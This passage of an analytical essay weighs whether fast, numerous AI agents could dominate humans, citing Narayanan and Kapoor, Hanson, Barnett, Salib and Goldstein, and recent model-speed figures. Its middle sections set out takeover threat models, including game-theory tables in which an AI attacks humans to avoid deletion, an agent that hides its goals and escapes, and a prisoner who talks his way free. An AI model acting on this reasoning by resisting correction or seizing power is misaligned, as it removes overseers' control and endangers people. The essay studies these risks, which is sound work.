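The difference in speed may matter most. A corporation can do many things at once, but it thinks no faster than the people who run it. Regulators, judges and reporters work at about the same pace, so they have a chance to catch up with it. If a company did everything fifty times as fast and its regulator didn't, the company would do a century's worth of work during a two-year investigation. The regulator could use fast agents too, though, and the company's physical work wouldn't speed up as much.

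Grace's comparison therefore counts against an argument based only on goals and ability. The case for fast human-level agents meets her demand for a difference between agents and corporations, because it already includes two, copying and speed. But these make agents more dangerous than corporations only if they bring power, so the case still depends on establishing premise 2.

### AI as normal technology

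Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world. They describe a chain in which greater capability leads to greater power, which leads to a loss of control. Many people who fear superintelligence assume that the first step can't be stopped, so they try to make powerful AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capability from becoming power, by limiting what AI systems may do and monitoring them. Narayanan discussed these ideas in an October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show called *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

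Their second reason for doubting that capability will quickly bring power is that organisations adopt technology slowly. Developers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations then change around them. The last stage takes longest. For example, factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. Large gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

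Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows adoption further. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it look better in tests than it was. Many people can also adopt a tool but use it for little of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

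The AI Futures Project answers that AI could transform the world even if most of the economy is slow to use it. In its scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armies. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation, so the usual obstacles to adoption barely slow them. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay, which is a serious gap if the question is who could dominate whom.

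Slow adoption also does little to stop agents that act without permission. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same would apply to an agent acting for itself. To counter misuse, they propose making society more resilient, for example with better cybersecurity and stricter screening of synthetic biology orders.

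Still, slow adoption would weaken Karnofsky's scenario, in which agents work throughout the economy before they turn on people. If banks, laboratories and power companies take decades to rely on agents, the agents will have fewer positions to exploit, and people will have longer to notice problems.

### Later versions and the evidence from 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main claim but have since said more about self-improving AI. In their September 2025 guide, they argued that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside an AI system. In a footnote, they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. In his July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said up front that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, perhaps through self-improvement.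 He took the possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it because new drugs, for example, would still need years of clinical trials.

The most recent version of this view is in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation on 10 November. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. They also say that society needs evidence about the prospects for self-improvement, among other things.

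The job market in 2026 has mostly fitted their view. In May they cited the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American economy, in which growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Narayanan adds in his lecture that employment of radiologists has grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would almost disappear within five years. Narayanan also thinks that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Agents have sped up the coding, but not deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result.

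His team also measured reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, copes with small changes and recognises its own failures. In models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters for takeover as well as for business, since one careless mistake can ruin a secret plan that depends on thousands of agents.

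The evidence from AI research is more mixed. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, an index of their essays at AI as Normal Technology. This is compatible with Claude doing a growing share of the research at Anthropic, because leading a supervised project is easier than choosing an original question and pursuing it alone. But METR found faster progress at Anthropic, which suggests that agents can have a large effect on a field before they can do all of its work.

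Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that produce great discoveries. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed four months later. He had allowed for exceptions in narrow areas, and computers can check a proof in a way they can't check a business strategy. Even so, the proof is a reason to doubt predictions about what AI can't do. It weakens his claim about power less, because that claim depends on how quickly people give agents authority and how well they can stop agents from taking it.

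The job figures show that organisations have been slow to replace people with agents, but they don't show what agents could do with stolen access. Narayanan also thinks that people should refuse to let AI own and run companies, even if it is well aligned. His forecast therefore depends partly on people refusing, and competition could make refusing expensive.

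## The view that AI agents would live under law and trade

Other writers expect AI agents to do most of the world's work, and some would let them own property and sign contracts. These writers still doubt that the agents would rule humans or take their property. People with conflicting goals mostly get what they want by working, buying and bargaining, and the writers think AI agents would usually lose less by doing the same than by fighting.

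### Hanson's society of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed picture of a society of fast human-level minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em", short for brain emulation, is a computer copy of a particular person's mind. To make one, engineers would scan a brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. They could then train the em for a job and copy it a million times. Hanson thinks cheap ems would replace people in most jobs, and that the world economy might then double every few weeks.

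In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Many would last only a few hours, long enough to finish one task. Because copies of good workers would be plentiful, wages would barely cover the cost of running an em. Ems that lasted longer would work for perhaps a century of their own time and then retire to a slower speed. Humans couldn't live on such wages, so they would all have to retire. But they would own much of what the new economy runs on, and as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer.

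Hanson offers two reasons why ems might leave this wealth alone. The first is that ems and humans may depend on the same legal, financial and political systems, or on closely connected ones. An em that hopes to retire on its savings needs courts and banks that honour old claims, and if ems seized the savings of human retirees, no em could be sure its own were safe. The second is that ems may keep many social ties to humans, since an em remembers a childhood and may have living relatives. AI agents have no relatives, so only the first reason applies to them, and only if they own something that the law protects.

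Criticising the book on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but thought the case for human safety much weaker than it looks. Because ems would live through millennia in one human year, he calculated that even a 0.5% chance of each em generation expropriating humanity would mean a chance of around 40% per human year. That figure implies about 100 generations a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 years, there would be 40 generations a year and the chance would be about 18%, which is still high. Both figures assume that each generation poses the same new risk. They would be too high if institutions grow more secure with age, or if seizing human property required armies and factories, which would not speed up with the ems.

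Hanson replied, also on Econlib, that he had not meant to be as reassuring as Caplan took him to be. He expects the age of em to last only a year or two and says he can tell us little about what follows, so any reassurance he offers human retirees covers only that short period.

### Why trade may pay better than force

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, makes a related argument about AI agents with unusual goals. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he imagines an agent of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or commits fraud, someone may catch it and switch it off, and then it will get no more paperclips. If the law lets it earn money and own property, it can buy or make paperclips openly. But if its owner can delete it at any moment, it has good reason to hide its goal and try to escape.

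Barnett concludes that legal freedom would remove much of the motive for rebellion. He would still keep some controls on AI, and he excludes from his conclusion agents that want to steal for the sake of stealing, though he expects such agents to be rare. His argument targets premise 4, because an agent that wants resources can often get them more safely by trade than by force.

He relies partly on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that war between rational opponents results from a failure to bargain, because fighting destroys things they could have divided. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). If a war between humans and AI would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful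 division that gave each of them more than 40%.

By the same arithmetic, peace may leave the weaker side with very little. If war destroyed only 2% of resources and the AI agents had a 99% chance of winning, they could expect about 97% from fighting and humans about 1%. A peaceful deal would still be better for both, but it would leave humans with at most 3%. A reader who debated Barnett in the comments on his post raised this objection, arguing that such bargains amount to extortion and that their terms would get worse as humans had less to offer.

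The same reader pointed out that some harms can't be bargained over. For example, an agent might profit from a pandemic it secretly started, but it couldn't demand money in exchange for not starting one without revealing itself.

Barnett replied that people will control the physical world for some time, and that the survivors of such an attack would retaliate. Later, he argues, when agents do nearly all the work, humans will be easier to harm but also less of an obstacle. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in anyone's way. The comparison isn't reassuring, because farmers and settlers took most hunter-gatherers' land without needing to see them as a threat. Barnett expects humans to fare better than wild animals do, since humans can negotiate. But many hunter-gatherers also negotiated, and lost land that treaties had promised them. His other, more promising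 reason is that agents may want a rule protecting the less capable, because newer models will one day outclass them too.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that today's law makes conflict likely. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. An owner whose system shares 40% of the owner's goals would prefer one that shares 80%, so the owner has reason to delete or retrain the system, and the system has reason to resist. Each side also has reason to make its attack final, because a beaten opponent might recover and strike back.

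In this game, humans are one player and AI agents are another. Higher numbers in the table are better, and their order matters more than their exact size.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If humans keep the peace, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

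Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI already expects humans to switch it off. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose humans put the AI to work and treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it. If humans give up 1,500 of their 5,000 to do this, they keep 3,500, and neither side gains by changing course. But if an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999, humans couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that costs them money.

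Salib and Goldstein instead propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, since the winner could destroy the court. But courts can enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and they can make another one the next day. In the model, a deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

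| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking a peaceful partner no longer pays. But a side that expects an attack still does better to fight, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Peace and war are both stable, so each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other. If *p* is the chance that humans will trade and *V* is the value of lasting trade to the AI, the AI does better to trade when:

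*p* × *V* > *p* × 5,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000

If *V* is 10,000, the AI should trade as long as it thinks humans are at least 17% likely to do the same. It needs to be more than 50% confident if *V* is 6,000, and 99.9% confident if *V* is 5,001. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than war. They would also grant the rights early, while humans could still exploit AI systems safely, because giving up that profit would show that humans meant to keep the peace.

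The model leaves out discounting, the usual practice of counting later gains for less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but if the discount is too large, no number of deals is enough. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is again the better choice. A one-in-a-thousand chance that trade ends after any given deal has the same effect. With these numbers, peace requires a discount below 0.06% per deal.

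Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners. All this evidence also comes from people who needed one another's work or goods.

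### What humans could still sell

Humans might have something to offer even if AI agents were better at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour. She hires the accountant for $300 because she can earn $500 from legal work in the half-hour she saves. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers and save the chips for work it valued more.

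The argument from trade works only if keeping people alive doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. People need energy, though not advanced chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a robot could maintain a server for ten cents an hour, nobody would pay a person much more for the same work.

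The scheme also covers only a limited range of AI. Salib and Goldstein think an AI that could win a war with almost no loss to itself would attack humans regardless of its rights, so they concentrate on systems of roughly human ability. To keep these systems from becoming too strong, Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. The systems would also have no right to copy themselves freely, because a population that vastly outnumbered humans might no longer have reason to keep the peace. But premise 1 already assumes enormous numbers of agents, since their owners can copy them. Fast human-level agents could therefore become too numerous for the scheme to work, even without becoming more intelligent.

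### Who would enforce the law

Contracts and property protect humans only if someone enforces them. The reader who debated Barnett argued that human law works because nearly everyone cares about fitting in and following shared rules. Perhaps 1% of people don't, and the other 99% can police them. If most of the population were AI agents that followed rules only when it benefited them, citizens would have to worry about every agent that worked as a judge, police officer or tax inspector.

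Barnett thinks this overstates the role of human nature. He argues that people developed contracts and property because these helped them cooperate, not out of an inborn respect for them, and he expects rational agents to adopt such rules for the same reason. Another participant compared the agents to corporations, which pursue their own interests ruthlessly but mostly obey the law. The first reader replied that corporations also rewrite the law in their favour.

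Barnett explains why agents would want rules among themselves, but those rules could be reliable without protecting humans. For centuries, many societies enforced contracts between free people while denying enslaved people any right to their own earnings. Humans would be safer if the police and courts used AI agents that were reliably loyal to humans. But if people knew how to make such agents, they would have much less need to bargain with disloyal ones.

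### Would human property last?

At the start, humans would own everything. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that ownership would keep them in charge, even if everything stayed peaceful. Humans would become a kind of aristocracy, living on the income from a productive AI population. Landowning aristocrats once controlled most societies but lost most of their power within one or two centuries of the Industrial Revolution. Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, accepts the comparison but finds it less worrying, because many aristocrats invested in industry and prospered while their class declined.

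In a comment on Barnett's essay, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the aristocrats' share of wealth shrank because other people earned wages. AI agents might earn little more than their running costs, as Hanson's ems do, because anyone could make more agents. Humans would start with all the wealth and might keep most of it. But this would undermine the argument for peace, because an agent that earns only enough to keep running has nothing left to spend on its goals, so it gains little from trade and has less to lose by fighting. If agents earn much more, they have a reason to keep the peace, but they can also save and invest until they own most of the economy.

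Owners also depend on whoever makes the laws. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because trade with them is valuable. Retired humans would have less protection, since the economy wouldn't need their work. A government that no longer answered to them could tax their investments a little more every year, or let inflation reduce the value of those investments. In 1923, hyperinflation made German government bonds almost worthless without anyone confiscating them.

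Humans would have their own reasons to tax capital. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if AI did all the work, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more generous. Many people have no investments to retire on and would depend on such a tax, so a legal system that protected property perfectly could still leave them with nothing.

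Human owners could also get richer while their share of the economy shrank. Suppose the economy doubles every month, but human wealth doubles only every two months, because people spend some of their income and invest the rest less well than agents do. After a year, humans are 64 times richer, but the economy is 4,096 times larger. If they owned everything at the start, they now own less than 2%.

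AI agents living under law and trade would not dominate if humans still made the laws and commanded the police and army. Salib and Goldstein's argument doesn't require giving AI agents the vote. Barnett, however, expects human influence to eventually become very low, and his "peaceful human disempowerment" includes a loss of decision-making authority as well as wealth. If humans couldn't reverse that loss, AI agents would be dominant even if they had stolen nothing and harmed nobody. Barnett thinks this could be a good future for both humans and AI. He disagrees with people who fear a takeover mostly over how AI agents would gain power and whether that would be bad, and much less over whether they would gain it.

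## How fast and how numerous AI agents are

All five positions accept premise 1, on the speed and number of the agents, at least for argument's sake. Karnofsky's calculation of how many copies could run supports the claim about numbers. Writers often support the claim about speed by comparing computer chips with brain cells.

### The clock-speed argument

A synapse, the junction between two brain cells, typically fires between one and a hundred times a second. The clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second, at least ten million times as often. Some writers conclude from this that AI systems may eventually think ten million times as fast as people. At that rate, a system would do as much thinking in one second as a person does in about 116 days, and people would seem to it as motionless as plants.

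One researcher, who had spent about twelve years explaining AI risk to newcomers, illustrates the speed difference with a slow-motion video in which people hardly move while a train comes to a stop. The researcher says the video is slowed about 100 times and asks viewers to imagine a far larger difference. A reader calculated that it is slowed only 26 times, because the camera took 1,300 frames a second and the video shows 50. The smaller figure helps the argument in one way, because people look helpless even at a difference far smaller than ten million times.

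### One token at a time

In 2024 the researcher Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a chip's clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because no useful step of a model's work takes only one tick of the clock. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The main operation in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines large grids of numbers. On the A100, a chip from 2020, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one large enough to use the chip fully takes about 100 microseconds.

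A model must do many of these in order. It consists of layers, each of which works on the result of the one before. Erdil assumed 100 layers with two multiplications each:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, the model generates 50 tokens a second. The model can't start on the next token early, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. The chip can serve many other requests in the same 20 milliseconds, but this adds more copies without making any of them faster.

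Erdil concluded that the models of the time didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they were much better at working in parallel. His reasoning still holds, but his figure of 50 tokens a second is out of date. He reached it by assuming that owners want to keep their chips fully busy. If every multiplication took only 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second while leaving most of the chip's capacity unused.

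In practice, chips also lose time moving a model's data in and out of memory. The company Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and avoids much of this delay by keeping the model on the chip itself (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). Another way to gain speed is to use a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of masked or random text and refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

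Much higher speeds may be physically possible. In the discussion below Erdil's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run about a million times as fast as a brain. Building this hardware for GPT-3.5 would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as a leading chip contains. Another participant doubted that signals could cross such a large machine quickly enough. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because running many slower copies on the same silicon would earn more money.

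### A forecast for 2030

In 2023 a machine-learning researcher forecast what language models would be like in 2030, starting from their speed at the time. That April, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 1,200. The researcher estimated that humans think at 380 words a minute, which is about as fast as GPT-4 wrote.

One researcher's median forecast was that AI models would run at five times human speed in 2030, with a one-in-four chance of less than half human speed and a one-in-four chance of more than twenty times. The researcher was unsure because better chips make models faster, but larger models run slower. In one family of test models, a model ten times as large as another ran at about a quarter of the speed.

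An owner could also make each copy faster by spreading it over more chips. By the researcher's rule, an owner who accepts *k* times less total output can make each copy *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 5, a model that normally runs at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human speed, but all the copies together would do a fifth as much work.

To forecast the number of copies, the researcher used the same division as Karnofsky. The computation that trained GPT-3 could have produced about 900 billion tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens (380 words) a minute would take about 3,400 years to produce that many. The forecast for 2030 is 1.8 million years, with a likely range from 400,000 to 10 million. 1.8 million copies running at five times human speed would do that work in 2.4 months.

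This is far below Karnofsky's 300 million, partly because the forecast assumed a training run a hundred times smaller. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, so a hundred times as much training compute produces a model about ten times as large, and each copy needs ten times as much compute to run. The years of work therefore rise only tenfold. On this basis, the researcher thought the compute used in Karnofsky's training run would be enough for something closer to 18 million years of work.

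### Speeds in 2026

The forecast for speed came true early. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a faster way to run its model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), it writes up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times as fast as the standard service. Using the usual 0.75 words per token:

750 tokens × 60 seconds × 0.75 = 33,750 words a minute

33,750 ÷ 380 = about 89 times human speed

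The standard service produces about 54 tokens a second, which is about 6 times human speed. By 2026 the standard service was already faster than the median forecast for 2030, and the fast mode was most of the way to the 125 times human speed that the forecast expected at a higher price.

By October a fast mode no longer required unusual chips. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that the Ultrafast mode of OpenAI's more capable GPT-6 Astra runs up to 8 times as fast as the standard mode on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. OpenAI has already used its own models to help speed up the software that runs them. In November it extended Ultrafast to its newer GPT-6.2 models.

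Smaller models are faster still. The programmer Simon Willison collects examples in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* on his blog. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a reduced version of a coding model, passed 1,200 tokens a second in February 2026. The same month, the start-up Taalas reached 17,000 tokens a second by building Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, directly into a chip.

The conversion to human speed depends heavily on how fast people are assumed to think. The figure of 380 words a minute comes from research on inner speech, which found that people think in brief flashes of words. Expanded into complete sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute. The table uses both figures.

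| Model | Tokens a second | Times human speed, at 380 words a minute | Times human speed, at 4,200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 89 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 142 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 2,000 | 180 |

The larger figure for human thought may be fairer for a model that reasons in full sentences. But models often write finished code or arguments with references, which take a person much longer to write than to think about. Ultrafast is near the top of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed by the first measure and just below the bottom by the second.

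None of these figures is close to ten million. The only model in the table that is hundreds or thousands of times as fast as a person is far too weak to be a human-level agent.

### From tokens to finished tasks

An agent that writes 89 times as many words won't necessarily finish its work 89 times as fast. Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol in standard and Ultrafast modes on GDP-Val, a set of tasks from professional work. Ultrafast can write up to 14 times as fast as standard mode, but Er reports that it finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast.

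The difference gives a rough idea of how long the agent spent on things other than writing, such as waiting for a program to run. Suppose Ultrafast wrote 14 times as fast throughout the test. A task that took 100 minutes in standard mode would then have included about 88 minutes of writing and 12 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cuts only the writing, to about 6 minutes, for a total of about 18. Even a model that wrote instantly would take those 12 minutes, so it could be at most about nine times as fast as the standard one. If Ultrafast fell short of its top speed during the test, less of the time was waiting and the limit is higher.

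In another Cerebras test, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, although by Cerebras's comparison Ultrafast writes 11 times as fast. The two ratios may differ because of how much each model wrote per question and the time spent waiting.

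Developers can reduce some of the waiting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a feature that lets the model keep reasoning, or use other tools, while one tool is still running. The model can also divide a job among subagents that work in parallel. But the same guide warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask the user a question. If an agent thinks at 89 times human speed, then in the ten minutes a user takes to reply, it could do thinking that would take a human almost fifteen hours. Users can tell agents to carry on without asking, which saves time but removes a chance to correct them.

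Models also use more words than people to do the same work. The gap between Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's workforce in 2025 implies that GPT-5 used roughly 3 to 33 times as many tokens on software tasks as a person would think while doing them. If the same ratio holds for GPT-5.6 Sol, 89 times human thinking speed amounts to roughly 3 to 27 times human working speed, not counting time spent waiting. The true figure may be higher, since newer models use tokens more efficiently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the two models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens.

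Mistakes slow agents down further. Suppose an agent takes 6 minutes to attempt a task and succeeds 60% of the time. It will need 1.67 attempts on average, which take 10 minutes if a computer can check each result instantly. If a person has to spend 20 minutes checking each attempt, the average rises to 43 minutes. So an agent's advantage is largest in work that software can check, such as finding a password or making a program pass its tests.

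The Cerebras tests compare models only with other models. Comparing an agent's speed with a person's requires timing both on the same tasks and counting only the attempts that reach the same standard. AI can match people at a task and still be slower than they are, although people in these debates often claim that once AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster. One example, raised in the discussion of Erdil's essay, is chess. In 1997 a program on an ordinary computer could play as well as the best people only if it had vastly more time to think than they did. IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion at normal speed, but it needed a supercomputer.

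The first human-level agents could be slow for the same reason. Developers often get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer, so the first agent to match a skilled professional may need a huge amount of reasoning to do so. Agents at that level probably wouldn't stay slow for long, given how quickly speeds have risen since 2023. But for a time, they could be no faster than the people they match.

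### What speed costs

OpenAI charges more for extra speed. Fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast as standard, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Fast mode at twice the standard price per token. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra's fastest mode at six times the standard price.

A faster agent costs more per hour because it writes more tokens and each token costs more. An Ultrafast agent writes 8 times as many tokens per hour as a standard agent, at 6 times the price per token, so it costs as much to run as 48 standard agents. The table shows how many agents a customer could run for the price of 1,000 standard ones, assuming that they write constantly at the top advertised speed and that Fast mode speeds up GPT-6 Astra as much as it does GPT-5.6 Sol.

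| Mode | Speed of each agent | Price per token | Number of agents | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Fast | 2.5 | 2 | 200 | 50% |
| Ultrafast | 8 | 6 | 21 | 17% |

These prices are higher than the 2023 forecast implied. Under its rule, an eightfold gain in speed should cut total output to about 35%. But prices also include profit and reflect the scarcity of fast hardware. OpenAI will charge three times the standard price for Ultrafast on its GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027, and six times after that, which suggests that the price is partly a commercial decision. The price of speed has also varied between companies. Willison notes that in February 2026 Anthropic charged six times its normal price to run Claude Opus 4.6 2.5 times as fast.

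Customers who can wait pay less. OpenAI charges half price for work it may do in batches, and for several models it takes 40% off if it has eight hours to finish. Agents working through a long reading list can use these discounts, unlike agents that need to react to events.

A customer can also get more speed by accepting lower quality. A model with fewer layers runs fewer steps in sequence, so it writes faster but is usually less capable. When Willison asked Codex-Spark and the full GPT-5.3-Codex to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, Codex-Spark was much faster, but the full model drew a much better pelican. Ultrafast runs the same model on different hardware. Its customers pay more for the speed, but Cerebras found no loss of quality.

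The price of a given level of ability keeps falling. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task, so the same budget pays for almost seven times as many tasks. An owner can use the savings to run more agents or faster ones, but the agents still compete for the same chips.

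If OpenAI's prices are a fair guide to how much more hardware faster agents need, the hardware that could run Li and Bye's 33 to 171 million agents could run only 0.7 to 3.6 million at 8 times the speed, and together they would do a sixth as much work. Premise 1 is therefore well supported if it means that tens of millions of agents could work somewhat faster than people, or that a few million could work many times faster. It is false, on the hardware of the next year or so, if it means that agents as numerous as the human workforce could all run at close to a hundred times human speed.

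Owners can run different agents at different speeds, though. According to Harris, developers can move NVIDIA chips from one use to another as demand changes. A company could run a few thousand very fast agents for cyberattacks, trading and other urgent work, and millions of cheaper ones for everything else. Agents that gained control of a data centre could divide its chips in the same way.

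## What speed and numbers can and cannot buy

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, raised a doubt about premise 2 in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He distinguished "weak" from "strong" superhumanity, roughly what Bostrom later called speed and quality superintelligence.

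The fast dog makes no progress because dogs lack language and mathematics, and extra time doesn't supply them. Human-level agents already have both. Human minds produced every human insight, so agents of the same quality should reach comparable ones sooner if they think faster. Vinge himself thought speed alone could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner in a house whose jailers think a million times more slowly, which gives the prisoner a year to think for every 32 seconds of the jailers' time. He had little doubt that the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

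His question keeps some force because people also differ in ability. A competent engineer with a thousand years might never have the ideas that John von Neumann had in a month, and agents that only match the engineer might not either. Speed also doesn't fix specific weaknesses, so an agent that is bad at judging which research problems are worth pursuing will still choose bad ones, only sooner.

### Steps that cannot be hurried

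Even an excellent mind sometimes has to wait. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a special case of a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A 100-day project might consist of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for parts to arrive or cells to grow. If agents think 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if agents thought infinitely fast, the project would still take 20 days, so faster thinking can never make it more than 5 times faster.

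| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Very high speeds are therefore worth paying for only in work that consists almost entirely of thinking. In a project that is half waiting, going from 10 to 100 times human speed saves little additional time.

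The formula assumes that the slow steps stay as they are, but agents may be able to avoid or shorten some of them by thinking more. They might run a simulation instead of building a prototype, or find one experiment that replaces four others. If extra thinking cut the 20 days of waiting to 10, the limit would rise from 5 to 10. The formula also describes only a single project. With enough laboratories and machines, a large population of agents can run many projects at the same time, so it may produce far more results even if the first one takes just as long.

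Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter once AI does research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates the standard result that rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain growth while essential tasks still need people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. These results can both be true, since the outcome depends on whether, and how soon, agents can take over the slow steps too.

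### Dividing research among many agents

A manufacturer with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many robots by doing everything twice. Doubling the researchers and their equipment doesn't guarantee twice as much progress, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing.

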